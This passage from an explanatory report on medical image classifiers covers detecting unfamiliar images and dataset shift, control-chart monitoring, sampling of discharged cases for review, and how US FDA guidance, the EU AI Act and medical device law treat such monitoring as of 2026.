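| Only patients of one ethnicity | 63% | 84% | 93% |
| Only women | 7% | 8% | 4% |

The test needed about 30,000 training images to detect the change to images from women alone, and even then it succeeded only 79% of the time. Photographs too poor to interpret, which did not appear in the validation data, were much easier to detect and required only about 150 images from each group.

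This kind of monitoring can find problems that an OOD detector would miss. If a clinic begins to serve mostly one ethnic group, each photograph may look familiar because the validation data included similar patients, but the overall error rate can still change. The sensitivity of Koch's network ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups, so a clinic that served mainly the group with the lowest sensitivity would miss many more cases than expected from the average.

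### Why a new scanner shows up before a rare disease

The simulated changes were extreme. In the first row of the table, the share of images from patients with other eye conditions rose from about 10% to 100%. The test detected a change in image quality less often when the change was weaker. A disease that affects one patient in 10,000 would appear in only about one in 20 batches of 500 images, and a single image of it would barely affect the comparison.

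*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends control charts, which plot a figure over time and raise an alarm when it passes a limit. Suppose a hospital runs an OOD detector on 1,000 images a week and it normally flags 5% of them. The weekly count will average 50, with a standard deviation of about seven, so the hospital might set the limit at 71, three standard deviations above the average.

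| Event | Expected number of flags that week | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 50 | No |
| One patient with an unseen disease | 51 at most | No |
| A new scanner takes 200 of the images, and the detector flags half of those | 140 | Yes |
| 28 patients have the same new disease, and the detector flags 80% of them | 71 | About an even chance |

The patient in the second row may still benefit if a clinician looks at every flagged image, but nobody will notice that patient if the hospital uses the flags only to plot the chart.

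The last row resembles an epidemic. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) gives the arrival of COVID-19 pneumonia as an example of a new class that can make an existing model less accurate. Monitoring has a reasonable chance of detecting such a disease because many patients get it at once, but a rare cancer that appears once a year, at an unpredictable time, never produces a jump in the chart.

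A hospital could instead monitor the classifier's accuracy, but it would need correct diagnoses for recent patients, which can take months to obtain. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, therefore suggests tracking substitutes, such as the distribution of predicted risks and confidence scores, and periodically retesting the model on newly labelled cases. It also recommends monitoring subgroups separately, because stable overall performance can hide a decline in one of them. As explained earlier, confidence is a weak substitute for accuracy when the concern is diseases absent from the training data.

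More frequent monitoring finds changes sooner but produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. Koch and colleagues point out that even a real shift in the images does not necessarily make the classifier less accurate, so an alarm should start an investigation and not automatically shut the software down.

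It is unclear how many products have such monitoring. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023) examined IDx-DR, an autonomous screening system for diabetic eye disease now called LumineticsCore. The paper reported no known documented discussion of a monitoring protocol for it, and suggested this was because the algorithm is "locked", meaning it does not change after release. A locked algorithm still needs monitoring, because the patients and cameras can change.

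### Software that acts without a clinician

Safeguards matter most when the software's answer is final, such as a decision to discharge a patient. Three common safeguards are rules about which patients the software may assess, a category for uncertain cases, and a second review of some of its answers.

*Role of an Automated Deep Learning Algorithm for Reliable Screening of Abnormality* (2022) studied the chest X-ray program qXR in India. The program sorted X-rays from 35 centres into "normal", "abnormal" and "to be reviewed", with the aim of identifying normal ones with high confidence. The researchers included only frontal views of patients over six, and excluded X-rays that had incomplete header data or showed only part of the lungs, too much movement, or the effects of an operation.

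If a hospital wanted such software to report normal X-rays on its own, staff or another system would have to apply those exclusions to every patient. Some would be hard to automate, because Selby's team found that image headers often lacked the view. No exclusion rule can cover an unseen disease, because the hospital does not yet know that the patient has it.

The "to be reviewed" category helps with borderline cases, but a lung disease absent from the training data may get a very low score for every finding and so be classified as normal with high confidence. This is a particular risk for automatic reporting of normal X-rays, because no radiologist reads the X-rays classified as normal.

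Skin cancer software raises the same concern when it discharges patients with apparently benign lesions. The British Association of Dermatologists has asked for a dermatologist's input on every patient, which would provide a second reading of every discharge but use up much of the time the software saves. At the discharge rates in the two-site hospital study described earlier, dermatologists would have to review 2,500 to 3,100 discharges for every 10,000 patients.

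Reviewing a sample is cheaper. Suppose the software discharges 2,500 patients a year and a dermatologist reviews 250 of them. One of the 2,500 has a rare cancer missing from the software's training data.

| How the clinic chooses the 250 cases | Chance that the review includes the rare cancer |
|---|---|
| At random | 10% |
| Highest OOD scores, using a detector as good as Google's single network (AUROC 0.794) | About 45% |

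The second figure assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width. It may be too optimistic, because the software had already classified every patient in this group as benign, and the detector may also score the cancer as familiar. Even so, choosing cases by how unfamiliar they are would probably be a much better way to find rare diseases.

A random sample is still useful for measuring the overall error rate. If the dermatologist finds no missed cancers among 250 random cases, the true rate among discharged patients is probably below 1.2%. That would still allow up to 30 missed cancers among the 2,500, and the sample doesn't show how often any one rare type is missed.

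### US rules

In the US, software that analyses medical images to help with diagnosis is a medical device. Some decision-support software is exempt from the device rules, but this exemption does not cover software intended to analyse a medical image, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, which discusses the agency's January 2026 revision.

The FDA's main document on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers what manufacturers should submit before sale and how they should manage a product throughout its life. It is a draft, marked as non-binding and not for implementation, so it cannot require OOD detection or anything else. An earlier FDA plan put the final version on its "B-list", the documents that the agency would publish if it had the resources. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize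 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The final version will also be non-binding, although manufacturers have good reason to follow the advice of the agency that clears their products.

The binding US rules for many detection and diagnosis programs require labelling that describes situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality. A manufacturer could use this labelling to list important diseases missing from the training data. Such a list would help a careful clinician, but the software would still not recognise those diseases.

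A manufacturer that finds a gap may want to retrain its product. The National Law Review describes final FDA guidance from August 2025 on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out future changes and asks the agency to authorise them together with the device. Such a plan seems well suited to retraining on images from a new scanner. Adding a new disease could be harder, because it may change what the device is for and require a new application.

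General-purpose models that can name any disease raise separate questions. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on topics including risk assessment and monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper created no new duties.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with this year's changes. Two articles are the most relevant to unfamiliar images:

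- **Article 14, on human oversight.** The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and override its output.
- **Article 15, on accuracy and robustness.** The system must achieve an appropriate level of both and maintain it throughout its life. It should also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

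Neither article names OOD detection. The closest passage, in the Act's introductory recitals, mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside set boundaries. An OOD detector that withholds a label fits this description well, but the recital gives such mechanisms as an example of a technical solution and does not require them. A manufacturer could argue that a clinician's review and a clear warning are enough, though the experiments on automation bias described earlier give reason to doubt this.

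These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones them until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. It cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. The EU's Official Journal published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

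A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities, which might include some public hospitals.

The exemption could discourage manufacturers from adding OOD detectors to old classifiers after the deadline. If the addition counts as a significant change, the manufacturer might have to meet every high-risk requirement. Adding the detector before August 2028 would avoid the problem.

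It is also not settled which of the Act's requirements will apply to medical devices in 2028, because the Omnibus lets the European Commission limit those for which device law already provides equal protection. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also requires it to publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. A sentence in that template about diseases missing from a classifier's training data could affect practice more than the general wording of Article 15.

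### EU and UK device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to diagnostic software. Koch and colleagues explain that it requires manufacturers to have a surveillance system that monitors a device's safety and performance in use. If monitoring reveals a change in the images, the manufacturer should investigate the cause, check whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, and inform the authorities if it has to take corrective action. The researchers present detecting such changes as one way to meet these duties, but the regulation does not require this or any other kind of OOD detection.

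A Commission proposal from December 2025, now before the Parliament and the Council, could lighten these duties. According to a companion article in Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), it would put some software in a lower risk class, reduce surveillance audits to one every two years, and extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. If the change of class meant that a diagnostic program no longer needed an independent assessment as a device, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products would no longer cover it on that basis.

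Since June 2025, amendments to Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 have required manufacturers to run a surveillance system for devices in use and to report serious incidents. These general duties for medical devices do not mention OOD detection either. British and American regulators discussed their work on rules for generative AI at an industry conference this month, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

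Surveillance that relies on incident reports misses errors that nobody connects to the software, and even recognised harm often goes unreported. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites US Office of Inspector General figures showing that about half of patient safety events and harms are never reported.

### Advice to hospitals

ECRI, an international patient safety organisation, ranked the use of AI in diagnosis first among its ten patient safety concerns for 2026. According to TechTarget, ECRI warned that AI could increase the risk of missed, delayed and incorrect diagnoses, and cautioned against relying on it too heavily. The list does not count injuries, so it does not show how often such errors happen.

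ECRI advises clinicians to use AI to supplement their own expertise and says they need training in a system's proper use, capabilities and limits. For an image classifier, the most useful part of that training might be a list of the diseases it can name and some important ones it cannot. A dermatologist who knows that a program was never trained on Merkel cell carcinoma has a more specific reason to question a "benign" label on a fast-growing red bump than one who has only been told not to trust the software too much.

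The 2024 statement by five radiology societies covers monitoring as well as the purchase and introduction of AI tools, so a hospital's responsibility continues after it has tested a product. The hospital is better placed than the manufacturer to do some of this monitoring, because it knows when it has bought a new scanner and has the biopsy results and later diagnoses that can expose a wrong label. To use those results and diagnoses, it has to record which software version assessed each patient and what label it gave, including for patients whom the software discharged.
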